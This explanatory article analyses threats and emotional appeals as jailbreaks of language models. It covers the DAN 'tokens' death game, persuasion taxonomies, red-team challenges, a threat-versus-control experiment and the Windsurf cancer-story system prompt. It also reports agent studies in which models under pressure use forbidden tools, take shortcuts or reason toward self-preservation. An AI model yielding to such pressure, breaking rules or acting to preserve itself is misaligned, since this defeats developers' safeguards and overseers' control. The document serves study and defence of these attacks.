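# Threats and emotional appeals as jailbreaks of language models

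## What is a jailbreak, and how did threats come to be used in one?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users have looked for jailbreaks since the first weeks of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Some jailbreaks are technical, such as writing a request in code. In others, the user pressures the model in ways people pressure each other, such as threatening to delete it, saying that somebody will die without the answer, or begging.

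In a threat-based prompt, the user says that harm will come to the model, themselves or a third party if the model does not comply or does badly. An emotional appeal uses pity, guilt, affection, flattery or distress to persuade the model to comply. People also use both on benign tasks (those the developer permits), such as exam questions or coding jobs, to try to get better work.

### Sampling

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings, less probable tokens come up more often. Because each token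 affects the probabilities of those that follow, a small difference in the opening words can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in the next.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the twenty runs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

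The changes were concentrated where the rules are vague. Of the requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable by Larsen's measure, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Some of the variation came from the labelling rather than the models, since Larsen found changed labels even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draw. Larsen tested plain requests on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the percentages do not carry over to those systems. A refusal from the larger systems is still one draw from a range of possible answers.

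### Safety training

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, some of which contain material the developer doesn't want it to repeat. Later, safety training is meant, among other things, to make the model refuse forbidden requests, meaning those it should refuse under the developer's policy. Typically the developer trains the model on examples of good refusals, or has people compare responses and adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred.

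*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of the effect. It tested six models of that year on forbidden questions, without any jailbreak. Dolly, an open model that had no such training, answered 86% of the time. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 41%. That is still a lot, but the questions came from 13 categories of OpenAI's usage policy, which covered legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying as well as malware and hate speech, so a question could be forbidden without being especially dangerous.

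Safety training changes how likely a model is to refuse, but mostly leaves its underlying knowledge intact. *The Alignment Veto (2025)* gives some evidence of this. Models refused to answer some culturally sensitive questions even though their internal probabilities still matched data from human respondents. Across 16 countries, models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions in the same study, but also 12.4% of benign ones.

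Attempts to undo safety training provide stronger evidence. Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of such training, often fewer, consistently defeat existing safeguards. That would be very little training for a model that had to learn the subject from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues also built new models using data from which they had filtered documents about dangerous biology, and those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing material. A model that has learned to refuse can therefore regain the material much faster than a model that never learned it can acquire it. Trying to erase knowledge from a trained model does not work much better than teaching it to refuse, since *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that further training can often recover what developers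 tried to remove.

So a jailbreak only has to raise the probability of an answer the model can already give, and a few sentences of text may be enough to do that.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The word "jailbreak" comes from software security, where it means removing the restrictions that a manufacturer built into a device. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to language models and divides the attack into a query that the model would normally refuse and a block of text, placed before the query, that gets the model to answer it. A threat or a plea is part of this added text and doesn't change what the user is asking for.

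Definitions differ on whether an attempt has to succeed. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts any direct attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so a failed attempt is still a jailbreak. Under the definition at the head of this section, the prompt has to work. Because models sample their responses, the same prompt may then count as a jailbreak on one try but not on the next. It is therefore safer to give a prompt's success rate than to call it a working or broken jailbreak.

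Besides the limits that come from training, many applications set limits in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, normally by the developer. A bank might use one to tell the model that it is a financial assistant and should keep to that subject. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one stretch of text, which makes a different kind of attack possible.

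In prompt injection, an attacker places hostile text in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. A job applicant might hide an instruction in white type in a résumé to get any model that screens it to recommend them. This deceives the recruiter running the screening, who has done nothing wrong. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the limits the developer has set.

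People don't always keep jailbreaking and prompt injection separate. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained in 2024 that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" only for text planted in outside material. Its "direct" form, in which the user's own message overrides the system prompt, overlaps with jailbreaking. Shen and colleagues list prompt injection as one of the techniques used inside jailbreak prompts, and they use the term to mean telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. For threats and pleas, the important points are who wrote them and whose limits they target. In the cases covered here, a user writes them openly to the model.

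### Counting successes

An evaluator is the person, word list or model that decides, based on the response, whether a jailbreak worked. Yu and colleagues employed six people to sort responses into four levels, from outright denial to a detailed answer. Two people read each response and a third settled any disagreement. Larsen used models as evaluators, and two of them gave the same label to 89% of the responses they both labelled.

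The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, that the evaluator judged to have produced forbidden content. These two shares can differ widely. If a tester sends ten forbidden requests five times each, and the model complies with each request exactly once, the attack has succeeded in 20% of attempts and on 100% of requests. Yu and colleagues drew five responses for every prompt because sampling makes responses vary, so they reported two measures. One averages over all the responses, and the other uses only the most harmful of each five.

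A jailbreak's success rate should also be compared with how often the model answers the same questions without one. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered their forbidden questions in 68.5% of attempts on average across 55 jailbreak prompts, and in 99.8% with the most effective prompt. The average alone overstates the prompts' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time without them. In a few categories, the jailbreak prompts lowered the rate. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote a series of campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when playing a character with a different stated purpose.

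That baseline shows only the effect of the whole jailbreak prompt. To measure the effect of one part, such as a threat in the middle of a long role-play, a tester needs a control prompt, which is the same text without the threat.

### "Do Anything Now"

DAN, the best-known early jailbreak to use a threat, did not include one at first. In December 2022, a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI free of OpenAI's rules. In that role, ChatGPT gave opinions on Hitler and named a culprit for the Kennedy assassination, which it would ordinarily have avoided. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) identifies the student only as Walker. He told the Post that he wanted to see whether users could get around the restrictions.

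Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI of blocking it, though the company declined to comment. Others reworded the prompt until it worked again and published the results as numbered versions. By February 2023, according to Walker, just asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough.

A Reddit user called SessionGloomy posted version 5.0 on 4 February. It kept the character and added a game in which ChatGPT began with 35 points. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported that ChatGPT lost four points each time it refused a request on ethical grounds. According to the prompt, it would die when it ran out of points, which would take nine refusals. Users called the points "tokens", but they were unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model generates. The Post called the threat empty because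 users cannot shut ChatGPT down.

SessionGloomy and many other users said the prompt worked, and The Washington Post, relying on their posts, reported that ChatGPT went back into character to avoid losing points. Vice's reporters got ChatGPT to take on the role, but it then refused both of their requests, which were for the worst word it knew and a government secret. Neither account is strong evidence. People are more likely to post a screenshot of a success than of a refusal, and Shen and colleagues found that the comments under such posts were often about whether the prompt was effective. Vice made only two requests, and the second could not have succeeded because ChatGPT had no government secrets to reveal. The reporters also thought that OpenAI had added new filters by then.

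Better reporting would also not have settled whether the threat made Version 5.0 work. The prompt combined a threat with a role-play, and neither article describes a test of the same role-play without the points. The prompt may instead have worked because its wording was new, if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse the older versions, or because so many people tried it that some succeeded by chance.

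The points system spread anyway. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that circulated between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped them by similarity of wording. The group around the original character was the earliest and most widespread, and "tokens" was among its ten most characteristic words. It stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models. On the version of ChatGPT released that November, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested had a success rate below 10%. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%, which suggests that the new safeguard relied on recognising particular wordings.

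The models involved are long out of date. Jailbreaks still exist, but good ones have become much harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. By its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it examined, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

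Jailbreaks have advanced from a points game pasted from Reddit to a $14,000 attack, yet people still threaten chatbots and report that it helps. The first question is what kind of attack a threat is, since it usually comes mixed with a role, a story or an argument. The second is whether it works, meaning that a model answers more forbidden requests with the threat than without it. The third is what a test of such a prompt can show, since the answers vary from one run to the next and an evaluator has to judge each of them.

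## Where do threats and emotional appeals fit among the kinds of jailbreak?

Researchers sort jailbreaks in several ways, so where threats and emotional appeals fit depends on the classification. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) separates a jailbreak's technique, which is how the attacker builds the prompt, from its intent, which is the harm the attacker wants to cause. The two vary independently. An attacker can use a threat to ask for malware or hate speech, and could also ask for malware through role-play or translation into a rare language. Threats and emotional appeals are techniques, so they don't appear in lists that sort jailbreaks by the kind of harm. Lists of techniques can include them, though sometimes under other names.

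### Lists of techniques

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science research and used them to reword forbidden requests. They grouped the techniques into 13 strategies. Threats are the only technique in their strategy, while positive and negative emotional appeals share one with storytelling. Compliments and appeals to loyalty count as relationship-based, and time pressure counts as scarcity.

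Zeng and colleagues also call each strategy ethical or unethical, depending on whether it harms the person being persuaded. They class threats as unethical and emotional appeals as ethical. This division fits their example of persuading someone to stop smoking better than it fits a jailbreak. A user who invents a dying relative makes an emotional appeal but also gives false information, which they list under deception.

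Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, kept the strategies they thought most relevant to jailbreaks and fitted them into a wider taxonomy of seven families. Persuasion is one family. The other six are role-play and fiction, false claims of special privileges, overloading the model with distracting material, disguising the text of the request, giving the model conflicting goals, and feeding it false or gradually escalating content. Within persuasion there are six subcategories:

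- logic, evidence and numbers
- authority and social norms
- emotion, reciprocity and commitment
- repetition of the same instruction
- urgency and scarcity
- manipulation and coercion

Threats count as manipulation and coercion, which Giarrusso and colleagues call the most overtly adversarial form of persuasion. The emotional subcategory also includes praise, reminders of past cooperation, and the claim that the model has answered the same request before, which need not involve any feeling. Typing in capitals belongs to another family because it counts as a false show of authority, though a reader might take it for shouting.

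The subcategories overlap. A message saying that somebody will die within the hour unless the model answers fits three of them, because it uses pity, urgency and a warning of bad consequences. Giarrusso and colleagues allowed for this by giving a conversation as many labels as it needed.

Their conversations came from a challenge at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from drawing out gender bias to extracting a hidden word from the system prompt. Of 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. Of the 250 that used persuasion, 36 succeeded (14.4%), compared with 7 of the 110 (6.4%) in which students simply asked.

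That gap is weak evidence that persuasion helped, because the students chose their own techniques and usually combined several, and one of the nine tasks was far easier than the rest. The 14.4% figure also isn't for threats alone, since the 250 conversations include ones where a student cited a statistic or an expert.

Some students also tried DAN, which worked in 7 of 22 conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN as fiction combined with conflicting goals. That description does not include the threat in version 5.0's points game, so a count of jailbreaks by type can miss threats that are part of a larger prompt.

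### Does a taxonomy help to detect jailbreaks?

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether the taxonomy helps GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, detect jailbreaks. They gave it the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked it to name the technique or answer that the conversation was benign. GPT-5 identified 60 of the 91 as attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had missed without it, and missed 2 it had caught. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred tests.

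All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A long list of attack techniques may just have made GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. Ruling that out would also require testing benign conversations, ideally including some from people who were really upset or in a hurry. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy on attacks from the same challenge, so it may fit other people's attacks less well.

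In a harder test, GPT-5 read both sides of each conversation, except the model's final reply, and named the techniques used. The measure was recall, the share of the human annotators' labels that GPT-5 also found. With the taxonomy, average recall rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the subcategories, which separate threats from pleas. Even with the definitions, then, GPT-5 missed about four in five subcategory labels. Newer models may do better, but the categories themselves probably cause some of the difficulty.

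### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

Standards bodies go into less detail. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The latest edition, published on 4 August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists all ten categories, and none is for threats, emotion or persuasion.

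OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker makes the model "disregard its safety protocols entirely" (quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection*, 2025). Under that definition, a user's typed threat and an instruction hidden in a web page are both prompt injections.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The 2026.07 release of *ATLAS* (2026) has a single entry for jailbreaking, with no subdivisions. That entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, lists nine common strategies, including role-play, fiction, encoding and slow escalation over many messages. Threats and emotional appeals are not among them. The closest strategy is to present compliance as necessary for the user's main task, such as completing an evaluation, which raises the stakes without putting anyone in danger. MITRE describes the nine as examples, not a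 full list, so a threat that gets past a model's safeguards still falls under the entry.

NIST's split between direct and indirect prompt injection would make a typed threat direct, whatever it threatens.

These broad categories make sense for people who build applications. OWASP advises them to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens, so it matters little whether the attacker begged or wrote in code. But a company that files its incidents under these headings cannot tell how many involved a threat. Public records are unlikely to fill the gap either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, by OWASP's own account, recorded incidents alone would not put prompt injection in the top ten.

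### What people try

A taxonomy can also lack a category because of where researchers looked for prompts. Yu and colleagues sorted 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites into five categories with ten patterns, such as adopting a defined character or claiming that the request is a joke. None of the patterns covers threats or emotional appeals, although the collection included the successive versions of DAN.

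They then asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, with as many attempts as they liked. Half had rated themselves as novices and half as experts. Most of the experts imitated known jailbreaks, often reusing the same character names. Most of the novices began by simply asking, which always failed. Some of them then came up with an approach outside the ten patterns, saying that the story would keep somebody safe. One participant claimed to be under threat and in danger without it, and another claimed to need samples in order to tell real news from fake.

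Yu and colleagues named this pattern "Protective Imperative" and classed it as disguised intent, along with jokes and research excuses. In the taxonomy from Rome, the participant who claimed to be in danger would fit under emotion or urgency. Everyone who used the pattern got at least one detailed story. They had unlimited attempts against a 2023 model, so this is a record of what happened then and can't be read as a success rate, but it suggests that people with no knowledge of jailbreaks will invent an emergency without being told to.

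In *Can you be my mum?*, Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025) asked 21 students with no experience of manipulating language models to talk a small social robot called Misty into breaking its rules. The students had to get the robot to say it loved them, force them to train for a marathon, and tell them they had sung badly. Each student had three attempts at each goal, which produced 189 sentences.

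One researcher sorted the sentences into five techniques, and a sentence could show more than one. Reasoning was the most common, with 128 sentences, followed by gaslighting with 53, emotion with 39, role-play with 34 and bargaining with 16. Gaslighting covered insults as well as insisting on things that weren't true. The emotional sentences ranged from confessions of loneliness to three outright threats against the robot.

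Two of the attempts that Abbo and colleagues classified could also pass for appeals to pity. In one, a student suggested that an audience would decide, based on the singing, whether the singer lived or died. Abbo and colleagues counted this as reasoning, along with other attempts to add context and raise the stakes. The line that gave the paper its title, in which a student claimed to be an orphan and asked the robot to be their mum, was counted as role-play.

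None of this shows what works on a language model, because the study didn't use one. A researcher secretly operated the robot, its replies followed a script, and whether it gave in at the end was random. The students were also following instructions to break the rules. The study does record what people think to say when they try to persuade a machine. These students mostly explained themselves. They used emotion in about a fifth of their sentences and hardly ever made a threat.

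### Classification by relationship

All these schemes break a conversation into separate tactics. Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue in *Blind Compliance* that with some jailbreaks this misses the main thing, the relationship the user sets up with the model. They would describe such a jailbreak by the control the user exercises, not by what the model produces.

Ackles and Whitson argue that a user who gives a chatbot a new character imposes an identity on it rather than uncovering a truer one. They contrast this with jailbreaking a phone, which opens up capabilities the phone already had. People who share chatbot jailbreaks often talk about freeing the model, as if they too were opening up something already there. The user imposes the new identity by talking to the model, so the conversation is part of the attack.

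They then turn to training. Developers adjust models towards responses that people rate highly, and on Ackles and Whitson's account this leaves the models disposed to seek the user's approval. A user can exploit that by making refusal look like a cause of disapproval, and disapproval like a danger to the model. (Other researchers explain such jailbreaks by a conflict between the model's objectives.)

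To describe these conversations, Ackles and Whitson borrow from Evan Stark's book *Coercive Control*, which presents domestic abuse as a continuing pattern and not as a series of separate acts. Twelve of the categories they draw from it need no physical contact and so could apply to text. Five bear most closely on threats and emotional appeals:

- Threat makes compliance look like the target's own interest. Its tactics include threats to kill, to leave, or to withhold affection.
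- Isolation cuts the target off from outside support.
- Reality control makes the target depend on the controller's version of events.
- Instrumental affection disguises control as care.
- Protective leverage uses the target's concern for other people.

This scheme makes some distinctions that lists of techniques do not. It separates threats against the target from threats against somebody the target cares about. It counts a user's threat of self-harm as a threat, though many people would call it an emotional appeal. An order can include affection, as when somebody lays down a rule and declares their love at the same time.

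Ackles and Whitson compare the structure of two kinds of interaction. They say their argument about coercing a chatbot doesn't depend on whether it can suffer. They make no claim about a model's consciousness, experience or moral standing, or about the motives or character of people who write jailbreaks.

A security team would object on more practical grounds. It has to know whether the model produced forbidden content, and the amount of coercion in a conversation does not settle that. A polite request in code that gets instructions for a weapon is a breach, but bullying a companion chatbot for an hour is not, if the user never asks for anything forbidden. Ackles and Whitson also rely on outputs when they cite DAN's attack success rate to show how effective such jailbreaks have been.

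But a test of the output comes late. Giarrusso and colleagues, who don't refer to research on abuse, point out that the harmful purpose of a long conversation may become explicit only near the end. Labels for harmful content then give little warning of the earlier steps. A description of the pressure might help at that stage by giving a reason to watch the conversation more closely, though the test of whether the attack worked would still be the output.

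It is unclear whether this would help. Ackles and Whitson closely read one document and warn that not all their conclusions apply to other jailbreaks. They offer the categories as aids to interpretation, not as a coding scheme, so two readers might well label the same conversation differently.

### Features that separate the cases

For an experiment, recording a prompt's features is more useful than assigning it a category, because "emotional" can mean a plea, a compliment or a sad story in the background, and these may have different effects. Five features are enough to distinguish most cases.

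A prompt may describe a threat to the model, the user, the developer or a third party, though many emotional prompts contain no threat. The threatened harm may be deletion, injury, a lawsuit or the loss of a friendship. Emotion may give the model a reason to comply or serve only as a setting. One way to tell is to delete the emotional text and check whether a reason to comply disappears. The threat or appeal may appear in the user's message, the system prompt or a document that the model reads, and it may come in one message or build up over many.

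Three harmless examples show how the features work. In the robot study, a student threatened to break the robot if it lied about the student's singing. In an invented example, a user spends a dozen messages calling a chatbot their only friend, then asks it, as a friend, to take their side in a quarrel over the washing-up. In another, a user pastes in a letter about a grandmother's funeral and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling.

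| Feature | The singer and the robot | The quarrel over the washing-up | The funeral letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is threatened | The robot | Nobody | Nobody |
| With what | Physical damage | Nothing | Nothing |
| Argument or setting | Argument: the robot should be honest to avoid damage | Argument: a friend should agree | Setting: grief has no bearing on the spelling |
| Where the text sits | The user's own words | The user's own messages | A letter the user pasted in |
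| One message or many | One | Many | One |
| Kind of prompt | Threat-based prompt | Emotional appeal | Emotional context |

The same features describe the threat in version 5.0 of DAN, including details that the technique labels leave out. The threat is against the model, and the pressure builds over many messages. Researchers can also use the features to write control prompts. To test whether it matters who is in danger, they can replace the model with a stranger and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

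The table does not include what the user wants. Correcting the spelling of a letter is a benign task, even if the user mentions a funeral or threatens to delete the model over a mistake.

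## When is a threatening prompt an attack, and when is it an attempt to get better work?

Whether a threatening prompt is an attack depends on what the user asks for, since the threat can be word for word the same in both cases. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that its developer will delete it if it does badly. If the user then asks for a translation of a poem, they are trying to get a better translation. If they ask for a phishing email, they are trying to get past a refusal.

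To find out what the threat does, a tester also has to send each request without it. That makes four cases:

| | Without the threat | With the threat | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted request** | Ordinary use | An attempt to get better work | Accuracy |
| **Forbidden request** | A plain forbidden request | An attempted jailbreak | Refusal |

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School added a shutdown threat to exam questions and counted correct answers, so their study belongs in the top row. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) belongs in the bottom row because it tests whether a model fulfils or refuses a set of unsafe requests.

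A result in one row is not evidence for the other. If a model gets more exam questions right under threat, that does not show that a threat would make it write a phishing email, because it would have answered the exam questions anyway. Likewise, a threat that gets a model to write a phishing email may not improve its translations.

### The same sentences in both rows

A threat might still both raise exam scores and weaken refusals if it made a model follow instructions more closely in general. An experiment posted on a web forum tested this by putting the same short sentences in front of otherwise unchanged requests, some permitted and some forbidden.

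Of the nine sentences, one threatened to end the session for good, one said the user would feel let down without help, and one appealed to the memory of a grandmother. The other six flattered the model, offered it something in return, stressed urgency, said this was the only chance, told it to write like an expert, or told it to take a deep breath.

The permitted requests came from three standard sets of test questions: GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), MBPP+ (short Python programs) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The forbidden ones were the 440 unsafe requests in *SORRY-Bench*. The experimenter used six open models, a small and a large one from each of the OpenAI gpt-oss, Meta Llama 3.1 and Alibaba Qwen 2.5 families.

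The table gives the median change relative to the same models without the added sentence. A 34% fall in the last three columns therefore means that the models answered about a third fewer unsafe requests, not that the rate fell by 34 percentage points.

| Added sentence | Science accuracy | Coding accuracy | Misconceptions accuracy | Unsafe requests answered: gpt-oss | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
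| Threat | −1.2% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −34.0% | −13.1% | −36.3% |
| Guilt | −2.5% | +1.1% | −1.7% | −40.7% | −15.2% | −13.7% |
| Grandmother | −4.9% | +1.0% | −0.6% | −34.0% | −34.4% | −25.1% |
| Flattery | −3.3% | +3.6% | −2.8% | −33.4% | −13.9% | −14.9% |
| Favour in return | −4.0% | +1.3% | −6.4% | −34.0% | +5.6% | −8.6% |
| Urgency | −6.8% | +1.5% | −0.9% | −34.2% | −18.6% | −2.5% |
| Only chance | −2.3% | −1.5% | −9.3% | −32.0% | −3.7% | +0.7% |
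| Expert | −1.8% | −1.5% | −12.0% | −30.0% | +18.5% | +40.5% |
| Deep breath | −2.3% | +1.0% | +2.4% | −27.6% | +5.7% | −9.2% |

The sentences that improved performance on permitted tasks did not reliably increase compliance with unsafe requests. The threat went with slightly better code and with fewer answers to unsafe requests in all three model families. Urgency helped the Llama models most on the permitted tasks, with a median gain of 18.1%, yet they answered 18.6% fewer unsafe requests. The expert sentence lowered the median score on all three benchmarks and was the only one that reliably increased compliance with unsafe requests.

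The gains in accuracy are uncertain. The experimenter ran each performance test once, and the standard error on the coding test was about 2.8%, slightly more than the gain from the threat. The safety test is more reliable because it had 16 runs with different seeds, but the threat may not explain much of the change in the gpt-oss models. Every added sentence, including the advice to take a deep breath, lowered their compliance by at least 27%, so any extra sentence may have had much the same effect. In the Qwen models, the threat lowered compliance about four times as much as the deep breath advice did, so the wording probably mattered.

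The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the models under test. The threat was a single mild sentence, very different from a points game or an extended role-play. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rows can diverge, but weak evidence about threats in general.

### A definition

A threat works as a jailbreak when the request is forbidden and the model would have refused it, or refused it more often, without the threat. A single reply to a threatening prompt can't confirm the second condition, because it doesn't show how the model would have responded without the threat.

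A tester can estimate a threat's effect over many replies by taking the share of attempts that succeed with the threat and subtracting the share that succeed with a control prompt. If a model answers a forbidden request in 11 of 20 attempts with a threat and in 4 of 20 without one, the success rates are 55% and 20%, so the estimated effect is 35 percentage points. About four of the 11 answers would probably have come without the threat.

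This definition rules out some apparent successes. GPT-3.5 often answered Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions when they asked directly, so when a user threatened it and got an answer, the threat may have made no difference. It is unclear whether version 5.0 of DAN meets the definition, because the press reports included no control prompt. The threat in the forum experiment failed, because the models answered fewer unsafe requests with it than without it.

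The definition leaves out what the user intended. Someone who threatens a chatbot hoping for a better answer, without realising that the request is forbidden, has jailbroken it if the threat makes it comply. A fraudster whose threat changes nothing has only attempted a jailbreak. A developer repairing a model needs to know what effect the threat had, but a company deciding whether to close an account may care more about the attempt.

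The definition is also only as clear as the developer's policy. Where the rules are vague, as with copyrighted text, people may disagree about whether a request was forbidden.

### Pleading with a model that was wrong to refuse

A novelist asks a chatbot how plague spread through a medieval town, and it refuses. The novelist begs, explains that the book is due on Friday, and gets the answer. The plea is not a jailbreak, because the developer's policy permits the question and the refusal was a mistake.

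*The Alignment Veto* reports refusals of benign questions, which suggests that mistaken refusals are common enough to affect counts of successful attacks. A company that counts every refusal reversed by pleading as a successful attack will include some harmless requests that its model should have answered.

The novelist's success may still point to a weakness in the model, because the same plea might also reverse correct refusals. A tester can check by adding the plea both to forbidden requests and to permitted ones that the model tends to refuse. If the model then complies only with the permitted requests, the plea is harmless and perhaps useful. If it also complies with the forbidden ones, the developer has something to fix, even though the novelist did nothing wrong.

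### A person in real distress

Suppose a parent writes in a panic that a toddler has swallowed some tablets, and asks how many would be dangerous. A model might answer that question cautiously if the person gave no reason for asking. The emergency is an emotional appeal, but it also explains why the parent is asking, which can change the right answer.

If the developer's policy is to answer people who describe an emergency involving a toddler, the answer is not a jailbreak. Someone who invents the toddler will get the same answer, because the model receives only the text. The developer accepts that risk by choosing the policy, and may well prefer it to turning away real parents.

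Other requests stay forbidden whatever the reason, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon that could kill thousands. A plea that gets those instructions from a model that would otherwise have refused has worked as a jailbreak, even if the plea was entirely true, because the term refers only to the plea's effect on the refusal. Many people in distress ask for nothing forbidden, and a defence that treats distress as a sign of attack would fail them.

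### A threat from the developer

Threats can also come from the people who build the product. In February 2025, Willison's *Leaked Windsurf prompt* described a system prompt he had found in Windsurf, a code editor made by Codeium. He had heard rumours of an odd prompt, so he installed the program and searched its files for the word "cancer".

The prompt told the model that it was an expert coder who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. The coder's predecessor had been killed for not checking their work, and Codeium would pay $1 billion if the coder did the task well and made no unnecessary changes. The prompt therefore combined a threat, an emotional appeal and a bribe.

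A Windsurf engineer, Andy Zhang, replied that the prompt was "purely for r&d" and that the company did not use it in production. Willison had assumed that recent models no longer needed prompts like this, and wondered whether Codeium had tests showing that it still helped. Neither gave any results.

By the definition above, the Windsurf prompt is not an attack, because writing code is a permitted task and Codeium was trying to get it done well. A company that builds on another developer's model can still try to jailbreak it, for example by putting the same story in its system prompt to get malware written. A threat in a system prompt also stays in place for every request that follows, including any forbidden ones from users. Codeium could not tell from better code whether the model still refused those.

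### Rules that nobody asked the model to break

Coding tools now often run as agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as email, files and payment systems. Under pressure to finish a permitted task, an agent may break a rule without being asked to. This is not a jailbreak, because there is no forbidden request. The outcome to measure here is the rate of rule violations, in addition to accuracy and refusal.

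*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two tools for each task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do. Both tools were simulated, and the safe one always returned an error. The agent then received up to twelve increasingly intense messages, from senders ranging from automated systems to company executives. Some messages set deadlines, and others warned that the company would restrict or replace the agent. The rest concerned money or scarce resources, offered more power, or hinted that nobody was checking.

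Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% under it. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Without pressure | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

The agents understood the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they could use the harmful tool, they said no in more than 99% of cases. But giving the same tool a harmless-sounding name raised its average use under pressure to 64.2%, even though the warning about the damage stayed in place.

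It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the pressure. The baseline contained only the task message, while a run under pressure could continue for twelve more rounds, each giving the agent another chance to break the rule. A fairer control would have sent twelve neutral reminders. The safe tool also never worked, so an agent could finish only by breaking the rule. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) distinguish the outside pressure of urgent or threatening language from the pressure that builds up when an agent runs out of permitted ways to do its task.

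In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten newer models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Describing success as critical changed the rate by 0.0 percentage points, and adding an existential framing lowered it by 0.5 points. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in any condition.

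That result seems to conflict with *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which built 1,000 test cases around threats to the agent's own survival and reported that most models turned to risky ways of preserving themselves, at least in their reasoning. One possible explanation is that strong language has little effect when the model has an honest option. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only when the official procedure still worked, so they could not measure the effect of high stakes when it fails.

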